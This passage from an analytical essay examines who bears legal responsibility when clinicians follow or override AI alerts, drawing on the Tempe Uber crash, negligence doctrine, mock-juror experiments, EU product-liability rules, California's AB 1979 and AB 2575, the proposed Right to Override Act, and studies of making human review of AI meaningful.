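The Maricopa County Attorney's Office, whose county includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before and passed the case to another county to avoid a conflict of interest. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and returned the case. She recommended that the police investigate Vasquez further, according to Fortune (2019).

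Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

Vasquez is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone. Elish discussed the crash before prosecutors had charged anyone and before the NTSB had finished its report. That report shows that Vasquez had more control than the term suggests. She could see the road, she could brake, and on the NTSB's account she chose to look away. But she had no control over the braking delay, the disabled Volvo system or Uber's decision to leave her alone in the car. Blaming her for her own part was reasonable, but nobody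 answered in a criminal court for decisions that the NTSB found had made the testing more dangerous. The NTSB's findings couldn't make anyone legally answerable for those decisions, since the board doesn't assign legal fault and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

Suppose the nurse examines the patient, doubts the sepsis alert and follows it because the hospital's protocol requires it. She fits Elish's description much better than Vasquez does, since she is paying attention to her work.

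### Negligence and the standard of care

A patient who sues a clinician for negligence generally has to prove that the clinician owed the patient a duty of care, failed to meet it, and thereby caused an injury for which the law allows compensation. Most disputes are about whether the clinician failed to meet the duty and whether that failure caused the injury.

The duty is to meet the standard of care, which is roughly what a reasonably competent professional in the same field would have done in the same circumstances. A professional can be wrong without breaching that duty. Expert witnesses usually tell the court what the standard was, and either side can cite guidelines and hospital protocols as evidence, but a protocol isn't conclusive. A nurse who followed one may still have been negligent if any competent nurse would have seen that it was dangerous for this patient.

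Suppose the nurse follows the alert and gives two litres of fluid to a patient with failing kidneys, whose lungs then fill with fluid. The patient's lawyer can say that the nurse should have noticed the dialysis catheter and refused. If she instead rejects the alert and the patient dies of sepsis, the lawyer can say that she ignored both the software's warning and the protocol's instructions. The record of the override, including the written explanation the hospital demanded, is likely to become evidence.

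In both cases the court already knows the outcome was bad. Patients rarely sue over a correct override, so the court doesn't see the clinician's good decisions alongside the bad one.

Following an alert and dismissing it don't carry equal legal risk, and the difference depends on what the protocol requires. On the hypothetical ward where the software flags 100 patients and 15 of them have the infection, a nurse who dismissed every alert would leave 15 sick patients without prompt treatment, each with a warning on file. If she followed every alert, 85 patients would get blood tests and antibiotics they didn't need, but most would come to no serious harm and have no reason to sue. Fear of a lawsuit therefore pushes her towards following the alerts, even though most of them are wrong. If the protocol called for a treatment that often injured people who didn't need it, the same fear could push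 her towards dismissing them.

### Superseding cause

A vendor that sold faulty software, a hospital that wrote a bad protocol and a doctor who missed the error can all share the blame for one injury. Under the American doctrine of superseding cause, a later act can relieve an earlier party of all liability, but usually only if that act was extraordinary or unforeseeable. If a builder leaves a hole in the pavement and a pedestrian carelessly walks into it, the builder is still liable, because builders should expect some pedestrians to be careless. If someone deliberately pushes the pedestrian in, the builder has a much better defence.

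Suppose software recommends an antibiotic to which the patient is allergic, and a doctor orders it. The vendor could argue that its product only gave advice, and that the real cause of the injury was the doctor's failure to check the chart, which listed the allergy. It could also cite the label's instruction to review every recommendation. The FDA's exemption for decision support software helps the vendor argue this, because to qualify, the vendor had to design the product so that users could review its recommendations independently.

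The patient can reply that the doctor's mistake was foreseeable. In the mammography experiment, wrong suggestions often misled even very experienced radiologists. A vendor that knows about automation bias can hardly call a doctor's acceptance of a wrong recommendation extraordinary. The vendor's argument is stronger if the doctor did something more unusual, such as dismissing a separate allergy warning without reading it. AB 2575, a California measure, bans the superseding-cause defence.

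A hospital can make a similar argument against its own staff by pointing to a policy that the software only advises and clinicians use their judgment. The hospital will often have to pay anyway, because American employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work. It has more to gain from blaming doctors, many of whom are independent contractors. It may also prefer a verdict against one nurse to a finding that its protocol was negligent, because the protocol applies to every patient. The nurse can lose her job or face her licensing board even if she pays no damages.

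The protocol is her best evidence. The hospital will have trouble persuading a jury that she was free to reject this alert if its dashboards, deadlines and disciplinary records show that it expected staff to follow alerts.

### Disclaimers and contracts

Vendors also use contracts to protect themselves. They may decline to guarantee the accuracy of the output, state that clinicians are responsible for every decision, and cap their own liability at a fixed sum, such as a year's fees. They may also require an indemnity, a promise by the hospital to reimburse the vendor for claims that patients bring.

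*Health Care Information Technology Vendors' "Hold Harmless" Clause* (Koppel and Kreda, 2009) described contracts of this kind for electronic health records. The vendors reasoned that clinicians, as trained professionals, should catch the software's mistakes. *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024) advises hospitals to bargain over such terms when they buy AI.

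These terms bind the hospital that signed them but not the patient, who can still sue the vendor. The contract may, however, change who ultimately pays. Suppose a court puts a patient's losses at $1 million and attributes 60% of the fault to the doctor, 25% to the hospital and 15% to the vendor. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the vendor owes $150,000. If the vendor persuades the court that the doctor's decision was a superseding cause, it owes nothing. If it loses that argument but has an indemnity, it pays the $150,000 and recovers it from the hospital. Both outcomes give the company that could correct the software for every hospital less financial reason to do so.

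A contract clause that makes a clinician responsible for checking every output doesn't give her the time or information she needs to check it.

### What mock jurors decide

Few malpractice cases reach a jury, but lawyers settle the rest partly by guessing what a jury would do. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, reasoned from existing law that doctors are legally safest if they provide standard care, whatever the AI recommends. If so, doctors have little legal reason to accept unusual advice from an AI, even if it would help the patient.

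In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked a representative sample of 2,000 American adults whether a doctor should be liable for a decision that harmed a patient. Each participant read one of four stories, in which an AI system recommended either standard or nonstandard treatment and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice.

When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted its advice more favorably than doctors who rejected it. When it recommended nonstandard care, doctors who rejected the advice and provided standard care gained no similar advantage. Participants seem to have given weight to both ordinary practice and the AI's recommendation, and they judged doctors who departed from both most harshly.

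In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025), about 1,300 American adults read about a radiologist whom a patient was suing for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong. The table gives the rounded share who sided with the patient.

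| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50% | 64% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned that it rarely misses one | 34% | 56% |
| The AI flagged the abnormality | 73% | 79% |
| The AI flagged it, and participants learned that half of its flags are false | 49% | 73% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. When the AI had flagged the abnormality, the share of participants who sided with the patient was 14 to 17 percentage points higher than when there was no AI. When the AI had missed it too, that share was little or no lower than with no AI, unless participants learned that the AI rarely misses an abnormality. With that information, it was 22 points lower for the brain bleed and 9 points lower for the cancer. If jurors aren't told the software's error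 rates, buying it may therefore increase a radiologist's legal risk, even if it helps her miss fewer cancers.

Telling participants about false alarms reduced the effect greatly in the brain bleed case and less in the cancer case. A nurse who rejected a sepsis alert would want the jury to know how many of the alerts are false, but she can use that defence only if someone has measured the figure. A hospital that never checks how often its alerts are right also leaves her without guidance on when to follow them.

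These participants read short scenarios alone. Real jurors hear experts from both sides, get instructions from a judge and argue with each other, and any of these could change the result. In Bernstein and colleagues' study the radiologist's error was always a miss, so it can't show how jurors would treat someone who followed a false alarm and harmed a patient with unnecessary treatment. Neither experiment included an employer that required staff to follow the software. Jurors might sympathise with a nurse whose hospital gave her no real choice, or they might think a professional should have refused.

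### What courts have decided

Courts have given little guidance so far. Mello and Guha looked for American court decisions about physical injuries involving software and had only 51 to analyse. Few concerned AI, so lawyers have to argue by analogy from cases about older software, such as systems for managing drug orders or software built into medical devices. No reported American decision appears to settle whether a clinician is negligent for following a mandatory protocol after a wrong AI alert, or for overriding a correct alert.

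The best-known disputes don't settle who is responsible either. The Tempe crash led to a settlement and a plea, so no jury decided how to divide the blame between operator and company. The patients' case against UnitedHealth over nH Predict is about breach of contract, not negligence, and the court hasn't decided it yet.

The law is clearer in aviation, but it makes the operator responsible. Under American regulations, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft and has final authority over it. Elish notes that courts have consistently upheld this, even as automation has taken over more of the flying. Unlike a pilot, a nurse who needs a supervisor's permission to reject an alert may be held responsible without having the authority to decide.

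### Product liability in the European Union

The European Commission proposed two liability laws to deal with AI. One of them, the AI Liability Directive, would have changed the rules of evidence in negligence cases, where an injured person has to prove that somebody was at fault. The Commission withdrew it from its work programme on February 11, 2025, and Bauer reports that no successor is planned. According to Wilson and colleagues, citizen groups had criticised the proposal for protecting commercial secrets and leaving claimants with a heavy burden of proving causation.

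The other law, the revised Product Liability Directive, survived, and EU countries have to write it into national law by December 9, 2026. Under it, an injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

The directive expressly counts software as a product, including AI and software that runs on a remote server, which the 1985 law it replaces had left unclear. It applies to products that makers put on the market after the December deadline, so a hospital's existing software may stay under the old rules. For makers of AI, the main changes are these:

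- A court can order the maker to disclose evidence if the injured person presents a plausible case. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes a defect or its effect excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume either one, provided the claimant shows that it is likely. The maker can rebut the presumption.
- A maker can be liable for a defect that arises later from its own updates, or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update.
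- A maker can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person.

The directive also weakens the European equivalent of the superseding-cause argument. If a defect and another person's act together cause the harm, the maker remains fully liable to the injured person, though it may be able to recover part of the compensation from the other party. In the allergy example, the vendor couldn't reduce the patient's compensation by showing that the doctor should have checked the chart. It could still argue that the software wasn't defective, or that the doctor's decision was the only cause.

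Courts judge whether a product is defective by the safety people are entitled to expect, taking foreseeable use into account. A patient could argue that busy clinicians will foreseeably accept wrong recommendations, so a product that is safe only if they catch every error is defective. It is unknown how far courts will accept this argument. Courts could also presume a product defective if its maker breached safety requirements in the AI Act, but the Act's high-risk duties for medical devices don't apply until August 2028.

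The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so a patient whose insurer wrongly refused to pay a bill couldn't use it to recover the money.

The Product Liability Directive also covers little of how an employer uses the software, because a one-hour timer, a rule against overrides and a target for following forecasts aren't products. If the software works as its maker intended and the hospital's protocol causes the injury, the patient has to sue the hospital for negligence under national law, without the help with evidence that the AI Liability Directive would have offered. The rules on proof, employers' liability and the responsibility of individual staff vary by country. A hospital that substantially modifies the software could count as its maker and come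 under the Product Liability Directive, but one that only sets an alert threshold within the vendor's normal options probably wouldn't.

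## Can the law protect staff who override?

Liability law mostly decides who pays after a patient is harmed. It does little for a nurse whose hospital gives her a written warning for breaching protocol after she rejects a wrong sepsis alert and her patient recovers. Lawmakers have recently written bills for her situation. On September 30, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one, AB 1979, and vetoed another, AB 2575, which would have protected her more directly. A bill in Congress, the Right to Override Act, would go further than either.

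### AB 1979

From January 1, 2027, California health facilities, clinics and physicians must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed professional exercises independent judgment when AI informs a patient's care, according to *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), the law firm Holland & Knight's guide to the new laws. These providers also can't use AI to do work that requires a licence or to instruct unlicensed staff in doing it. Tools for administrative tasks such as scheduling are exempt.

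The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists, summarized the main duty a little differently in August, saying that professionals must "retain their ability to exercise independent professional judgement". Assemblymember Mia Bonta, who wrote the bill, used similar words after it passed. On this reading, a hospital complies if its nurses can reject an alert, even if none ever considers doing so. But it also helps the nurse, because it protects each professional's judgment about her own patient. If the law only required some licensed professional to use judgment, a supervisor who had never seen the patient might be enough.

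Earlier drafts were stricter. The April version, described in the California Assembly's *AB 1979* (2026), required a facility to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the software's output. A duty to take "reasonable steps" is weaker, because a hospital that trained its staff and wrote a sensible policy could argue that it had complied, even if nurses went on following every alert.

Hospital groups, insurers and technology companies still opposed the bill, arguing that its definition of AI was too broad and could include widely used tools that other rules already cover, according to KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026). The definition may also be too narrow to protect some nurses. It covers AI systems that help with diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care, so it may leave out an alert that runs on a fixed checklist, even though a protocol attached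 to that alert can put a nurse under the same pressure.

If the nurse's hospital requires a supervisor's permission to reject an alert, she could tell the supervisor that AB 1979 protects her judgment. But the law sets no procedure for overriding, and they are unlikely to agree on what counts as a reasonable step while the one-hour timer runs. If she complained afterwards, she would have to show that the hospital had done too little to let its staff use their judgment, and one unhelpful supervisor might not be enough to prove that.

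A violation counts as unprofessional conduct, so the Medical Board and other professional boards enforce the law. These boards license people, while the state's Department of Public Health licenses hospitals. A board can discipline a doctor, but it can't withdraw the nurse's warning or reinstate her.

### How AB 2575 changed

AB 2575 dealt directly with punishment. Assemblymember Liz Ortega introduced it in February 2026, and the California Labor Federation and the California Nurses Association, which is a union, sponsored it. The bill changed a great deal before the legislature passed it on August 31.

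| Version | An employer could not retaliate against a worker | Information about the software |
|---|---|---|
| March 18 to April 9 | Because of an override, or a request to override | Detailed notice to staff, and in early April also to patients |
| April 23 | "Based solely on" overriding or relying on the software | Detailed notice to staff, 90 days before a new system |
| June 18 | Same as April 23 | Summaries for staff who ask |
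| August 31 (final) | Same, but staff must also follow most written policies | No requirement |

The word "solely", added in April, made the protection much weaker. In March, the bill banned retaliation "because of" an override, according to the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *AB 2575* (2026). The April version also stopped covering requests to override. A nurse who needs permission to override must ask first, and under the April wording a hospital could argue that it had punished her for asking, before she had overridden anything.

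The early drafts would also have banned employers from using technology to replace a worker's professional judgment. Technology groups objected that software that checks scans for tumours already replaces part of a radiologist's judgment and benefits patients. Ortega agreed to drop the ban and the notice to patients (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 2575*, 2026).

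The June version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026) would have let staff ask for a summary of how the developer had validated the software and how well it performed. The final bill dropped this provision. Newsom did sign SB 503, a law on biased software that requires developers to give hospitals documents about performance and training data. A hospital will therefore have some of the facts the nurse needs, but she may still have trouble getting them.

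Some late changes strengthened AB 2575. The final text, reproduced by the bill tracker GovBuddy in *AB 2575* (2026), required workers to follow their employer's written policies, except any that made them "accept, defer to, or refrain from overriding" the software. Without that exception, a hospital could have treated every override as a breach of protocol, and the bill would have protected almost nobody. The bill would also have let the Labor Commissioner, who enforces California's employment laws, investigate complaints, order temporary relief and fine employers.

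The bill's other main provision barred anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the software from escaping liability in a patient's lawsuit by arguing that a worker's failure to override it was a superseding cause. Defendants could still have argued that the worker was partly at fault, which might have reduced the defendants' share of the damages, or that they had taken precautions, such as giving clear warnings about the software's limits. The ban did not apply to malpractice suits against individual clinicians.

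### What the nurse would have had to prove

Under AB 2575, the nurse could have rejected the alert if the decision was within her scope of practice, meaning the work her licence allows. The final bill did not require the hospital to make rejecting an alert quick, so she might still have had to choose between waiting for permission and breaking the rule. If the hospital had then given her a warning, she could have complained to the Labor Commissioner.

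The result would have depended partly on how the hospital worded its protocol. A rule to give antibiotics within an hour of every alert requires staff to accept the software's output, so the hospital could not have relied on that rule. A rule to phone a doctor before departing from the protocol is harder to classify. The nurse could call it a ban on overriding without permission, while the hospital could call it an ordinary way to get a second opinion.

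A law that protects staff who override software might not cover a nurse who refuses a colleague's order. When a charge nurse demands a treatment because of an alert, as happened to Adam Hart, a hospital could argue that the nurse who refuses is disobeying a colleague rather than overriding software.

### The arguments over AB 2575

Ortega argued that hospital staff face pressure to defer to AI and then take the blame when its advice is wrong, so the bill protected workers who relied on the software as well as those who overrode it. The nurses' union argued that state law did little to protect professional judgment or make anyone accountable when AI contributes to harm. Its president, Sandy Reding, said in the California Nurses Association's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* that nurses catch errors every day that would otherwise reach patients. Experiments support a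 more modest claim, that reviewers catch some of the machine's errors and miss many. Even when a nurse does spot an error, fear of acting on it can keep her from helping the patient.

The opponents included hospitals, insurers, technology companies and the California Medical Association, which represents doctors. The association may have opposed a bill that protected clinicians' judgment partly because many doctors own practices, so they could have faced complaints as employers and lawsuits as the people who chose the software.

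*Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), the California Hospital Association's coalition letter to the state Senate dated August 18, warned that a worker would have "unrestrained authority" to override the software without review. It also claimed that hospitals would be unable to correct mistakes through discipline or peer review, in which colleagues examine a clinician's decisions. That claim goes too far, because since April the bill had preserved every worker's duty to meet the standard of care. A hospital could still have disciplined a nurse for dangerous treatment, whether or not she had overridden an alert to give it.

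The coalition's complaints about paperwork had more substance. It argued that the disclosure rules assumed every tool was a modern AI model, so hospitals with older software would have to fill in categories that didn't apply. It also pointed out that the fixed cost of compliance would be hardest to bear for small hospitals and those serving poor patients. Lawmakers removed the disclosure rules before the final vote, which resolved the first complaint and part of the second.

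Even so, a manager who thought a nurse had made a dangerous mistake might have hesitated to act under the bill, because doing so could have led to a state investigation, even if the hospital would have been cleared. The union would reply that managers should hesitate before punishing someone for an override. The bill would probably have had both effects, and nobody has measured which would be larger.

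### The governor's reasons

According to Holland & Knight, Newsom objected that the "solely based on" test was impractical and that the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards of care. He praised the bill's goals and urged the legislature to return to them.

His objection to the test is good. Suppose the hospital's warning letter gives two reasons, that the nurse rejected the alert and that she filed her written explanation ten minutes late. Even if the hospital has never warned anyone for a late form, the bill, read literally, would not protect her, because the override was not the only reason. Employers can usually find a second reason, especially if their rules set deadlines and require paperwork for every override.

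However, the bill's March wording didn't have the flaw that Newsom identified. Lawmakers introduced it in April when they added "solely" in a package of amendments meant to answer opponents' concerns. They could also have borrowed from California's general whistleblower law. A worker suing under that law has to show that her protected act contributed to the punishment, and the employer must then prove that it would have punished her anyway. Under that test, the late form would help the hospital only if it could show that it would have warned her for lateness alone.

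The objection about medical expertise is weaker. The final bill required the commissioner to decide why the hospital had acted, but expressly did not require a ruling on whether the nurse had met the standard of care. The two questions can still overlap. If the hospital claims it disciplined her because no competent nurse would have skipped the blood test, the commissioner has to decide whether that was the real reason, which is hard without knowing whether the claim makes medical sense.

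But juries without medical training decide malpractice cases with the help of expert witnesses, and a commissioner could use experts too. Some useful evidence requires no medical knowledge. If the hospital punished nurses whose overrides turned out badly but never punished anyone for following a wrong alert, it was probably objecting to the overrides rather than to poor care.

Johnson (2026) reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that unions got seven of the nine AI bills they had lobbied for. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Labor Federation, told him that they still had work to do on AI in health care. One of the seven, SB 947, may help a nurse a little from July 2027. It bars employers from disciplining or dismissing someone based only on software output, so a manager needs other evidence, such as a supervisor's review or the person's work. If hospital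 software scored the nurse as a poor performer because she rejected many alerts, the score alone could not justify a warning. But a manager who opened one patient's chart and saw that she had broken the protocol would have other evidence.

### The Right to Override Act

U.S. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* on October 9, 2025, and the Senate referred it to its health committee. It is not law and will lapse unless Congress passes it before its current term ends in January 2027.

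The bill covers more software than the California laws, because it includes algorithms based on clinical guidelines as well as those that learn from data. It also covers more people. Doctors who have admitting privileges at a hospital but aren't employed there would have the same rights as its staff, and so would clinicians who decide on coverage for insurers. Unlike California's SB 1120, the federal bill could limit how insurers enforce performance targets. It counts a poor performance review as punishment, so an insurer could break the law by marking down a clinician because she departed from the software's forecasts.

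Employers that use such software would have to do the following:

- Adopt a policy that lets professionals override an output "in a timely manner" when they judge this appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law.
- Train them to use the software, including when and how to override it, how the developer built it and what its limits are.
- Set up a committee with at least as many non-managers as managers, and with members from any union that represents the staff. It would meet at least every three months.
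- Let staff report problems, such as wrong or biased outputs that they often have to override.

The committee would only advise. The employer has to review its suggestions but can reject them, so the committee could discuss a bad protocol every quarter without getting it changed.

The federal bill would put the nurse in a much stronger position on the day of the alert than either California bill would. It leaves the decision to the professional's judgment, so a rule requiring a supervisor's permission would probably violate it. Requiring a short written explanation would probably be allowed if it didn't delay her. Congress would leave regulators or courts to define "timely", but an override process that takes longer than the one-hour timer could hardly qualify.

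If the hospital punished her afterwards, she could complain to the Department of Labor. The bill takes its burden of proof from a federal law that protects aviation whistleblowers, which works like the California test. She would have to show that her override contributed to the warning, and the hospital would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have warned her anyway. Her protection would depend on her judgment at the time of the override, not on whether later tests proved her right about the patient.

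The banned punishments include dismissal, formal discipline, a worse schedule, a lost promotion and a retaliatory investigation. The protection would also cover staff who complain about the software or discuss a possible violation with a colleague. An employer could pay up to $76,987 for each violation and ten times that for a repeat. The nurse could also sue, and a court could award her up to three times her losses, plus between $5,000 and $20,000 for each unlawful punishment. The court could also order the hospital to take her back while the case continued.

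None of this would protect her if a patient sued. The bill states that it gives clinicians no defence to malpractice or negligence claims over an override, so she could keep her job and still lose a lawsuit about the same decision.

The hospitals' objection to AB 2575, that staff could reject useful advice on subjective grounds, applies more strongly to the federal bill, because AB 2575 expressly preserved the duty to meet the standard of care and the federal bill has no equivalent passage for employers. If a hospital disciplined a nurse who sincerely but incompetently dismissed a correct alert, it would have to argue that it was punishing poor care and not the override, although they were the same act. Congress could fix this by adding California's wording.

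### Who may see the override records

The bill's hardest problem is that managers can use software's records of each override to find and punish staff who disagree with the machine, while safety teams can use the same records to find clinicians who are putting patients at risk. The bill would require employers to prohibit sharing override data about a specific professional, or about a group so small that someone could identify its members.

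Raw override rates are poor evidence of unsafe practice. Suppose three nurses each get 50 sepsis alerts a month, of which 6 are correct, roughly the rate for Epic's original model in Michigan.

| Nurse | What she does | Override rate | False alerts followed | Correct alerts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rejects only the false alerts | 88% | 0 | 0 |
| B | Rejects every alert | 100% | 0 | 6 |
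| C | Follows every alert | 0% | 44 | 0 |

Nurse A makes no mistakes, but a manager who ranked the three nurses by compliance would put her close to nurse B, who misses six sick patients. Nurse C would come first despite following 44 false alerts. Telling a careful nurse from a dangerous one requires checking what happened to the patients.

The bill still lets employers review the software's performance. The hospital could report that staff on a large ward reject 88% of alerts and that 12% of alerts are correct, which would show that the alerts are poor without exposing any individual. On a night shift with two nurses, even a figure for the whole shift could identify them, so the hospital would have to combine figures from several weeks or wards.

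Employers could also share data about an individual with a patient, or the patient's representative, to tell them about a decision in that patient's care. They could do the same in a civil, criminal or administrative action that involves malpractice, negligence or a violation of any law. The second exception could help the nurse as well as a patient who sues her. If she claimed that the hospital had punished her unlawfully, she could ask for records showing how it treated colleagues who followed the same alerts.

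Neither exception clearly covers a hospital's own peer review. Suppose nurse B's patient dies of sepsis, and three experienced nurses want to examine what she did. The record that she dismissed the alert is override data about a specific professional. Their confidential meeting probably isn't an administrative action, which usually means a proceeding before a government agency. The nurses might therefore be unable to use the record to help prevent another death, even though a lawyer could use it in a lawsuit.

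The bill doesn't define "sharing". If it only means sending data outside the hospital, peer review could continue, but so could a dashboard that shows a ward manager each nurse's override rate. If it includes passing data between departments, the dashboard would be illegal, and peer review might be too. Lawmakers could resolve this by letting a clinical review panel see the record when a patient has come to harm, while barring the use of individual override rates in setting pay and targets or in performance reviews. The panel's review could still lead to discipline, but only after colleagues had looked at the case.

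### Union contracts

Without waiting for a new law, a union can negotiate protections that neither Congress nor California has adopted. The Right to Override Act would leave union contracts in place. A contract can also provide faster enforcement. American union contracts commonly require "just cause" for discipline and let a worker file a grievance, which an independent arbitrator decides if the union and employer can't agree. In a just-cause case, the employer generally has to prove that the punishment was justified, so the nurse wouldn't need to prove the hospital's motive.

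Her position at the bedside is weaker. Arbitrators usually expect employees to obey an order first and file a grievance later, with exceptions for orders that are illegal or dangerous. This works for a dispute about holiday dates, but a grievance can't undo the effects of giving a patient two litres of fluid. If the contract doesn't mention overrides, the nurse would have to persuade the arbitrator that following the protocol was dangerous enough to excuse her refusal. Her notes from that day would matter a great deal, particularly what she saw when she examined the patient, when she called a doctor, and what the supervisor told her to do.

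An express clause would remove much of that risk. It would need to let a nurse reject an output within her scope of practice without permission, and state that a hospital protocol can't cancel this right. A promise to consult the union before buying new software provides neither protection.

Contracts also protect only the workers they cover. The California Nurses Association has more than 100,000 members in over 200 facilities in the state, so a clause won at all of them would cover many nurses. A nurse at a hospital without a union would have to rely on AB 1979 and older laws against retaliation, such as California's ban on punishing hospital staff who complain about the quality of care.

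## What would make human review meaningful?

A law or a union contract can protect a nurse who rejects a wrong alert, but she still has to notice that the alert is wrong. Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that most oversight rules assume people can catch such errors. He examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents on how governments should use algorithms. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, some tell staff to use their discretion, and some require meaningful human involvement. They rarely cite evidence that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and Green found that most research suggests people can't do it reliably.

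Green thinks rules that require human oversight can do harm, because they make a faulty system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about COMPAS, software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, but it let judges consult the software as long as they used their own discretion. Green replies that the court had little evidence that a judge's discretion would make COMPAS good enough to use. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a false facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although by his own account the system was wrong 96% of the time.

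Green is a little harsher on human reviewers than the experiments with doctors justify, since the doctors did catch some errors. But a reviewer who catches a third of the errors can still make a bad system look safe. Green also points out that it is odd for an employer to buy software because it predicts better than the staff, then rely on the same staff to find its mistakes.

### Proof before deployment

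Green wants government agencies to justify each high-stakes system in writing before they use it, but he doesn't want to abolish human review or ban all algorithms. An agency would first have to show that the use is acceptable, because better review can't fix a system that violates people's rights. It would then consider how much the decision depends on individual circumstances and how trustworthy the software is. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the software is poor, people should decide without it.

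If the agency wanted people and software to work together, it would have to test them together. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public to find the obvious problems, then experiments with the professionals who would use the system. The agency could go ahead only if the software improved the professionals' decisions and they could do the checking expected of them. It would also have to publish its case for using the software and get approval from the public or an elected body. City departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, already need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring how staff used the system.

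A hospital that followed this plan would have to show that nurses working with the sepsis model's alert, the protocol and the timer made better decisions than nurses without them. The developer's accuracy figures for the model wouldn't be enough. If the hospital used the model without that evidence, Green would hold its leaders mainly responsible for the resulting mistakes, though he wouldn't excuse staff completely. His proposal covers governments. A private hospital doesn't answer to a city council, but its board could demand the same evidence and publish it.

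Testing costs money and can delay care that saves lives. In the Saudi trial, fewer patients died when sepsis alerts were in use, so a hospital that spent a year testing similar alerts before using them would lose some patients it could have saved. A small hospital may have nobody who can run an experiment, and the developer may release a new version before the results are ready.

Green accepts that his process is a burden and intends it only for high-stakes uses. A better reason to accept the burden is that a hospital can't know in advance whether its software resembles the Saudi alerts or Epic's original sepsis model, which mostly flagged the wrong patients. Some of the evidence is also easy to collect. The hospitals near Boston ran Epic's second version silently, and the Saudi hospitals switched on their alerts in a random order, which let them test the alerts during the rollout. Small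 hospitals could use larger ones' results to some extent, but Green notes that staff respond differently depending on how each institution sets up its system.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

A hospital could also test a form of review in which the reviewer records her own answer before she sees the software's, and can then change it. If the two answers differ, she has a reason to look again. The hospital can then use the record to check whether the software corrected or misled her.

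In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) included this design in an experiment with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In the simple designs, participants immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation. In the "cognitive forcing" designs, which aimed to make them think, they had to answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click to see it.

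The table covers only the meals that the AI got wrong.

| Design | Chose the right ingredient | Followed the AI's wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | Not applicable |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. It didn't improve accuracy across all the meals, which suggests that participants also rejected more of the AI's correct suggestions. The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than a short wait. Participants found these designs more complex, and they tended to dislike and distrust the ones that protected them best. People who enjoy difficult thinking benefited most.

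Other prompts may help. According to *First Impressions* (2026), Li and colleagues found that combining explanations with guided reflection reduced overreliance and made people's predictions of diabetes more accurate.

The results for doctors are less encouraging. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, had 70 American physicians diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who consulted it from the start scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing its advice. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who consulted the AI first did about 9 percentage points better (95% confidence interval 1 to 16).

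These results may not conflict. GPT-4 alone scored close to 90%, and its answers contained no planted errors, so physicians could do well by following it. Answering first is more likely to help when the software is wrong. A hospital would want to see professionals tested in both orders, with planted errors, which neither experiment did.

In the trial, physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. GPT-4 had instructions to analyse the case independently, but the transcripts suggested that it relied on the physicians' answers. To give an independent opinion, the software has to produce its output without access to the reviewer's answer.

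Answering before seeing the AI's answer might also make a reviewer stick to a mistake. In an exploratory analysis of 27 people in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), those who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's, even after the analysis controlled for which answers were correct. The analysis doesn't show whether recording an answer makes people more confident in it.

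This design suits scans and insurance claims better than alerts, because an alert reveals the software's assessment just by appearing. A hospital could still hide the score until a nurse has looked at the patient's chart. It should save such steps for decisions that can do serious harm, since too much friction can increase people's mental load and worsen their work, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

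### One reader or two

Software can also set how much human attention each case gets. In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also helped the radiologists look for cancers.

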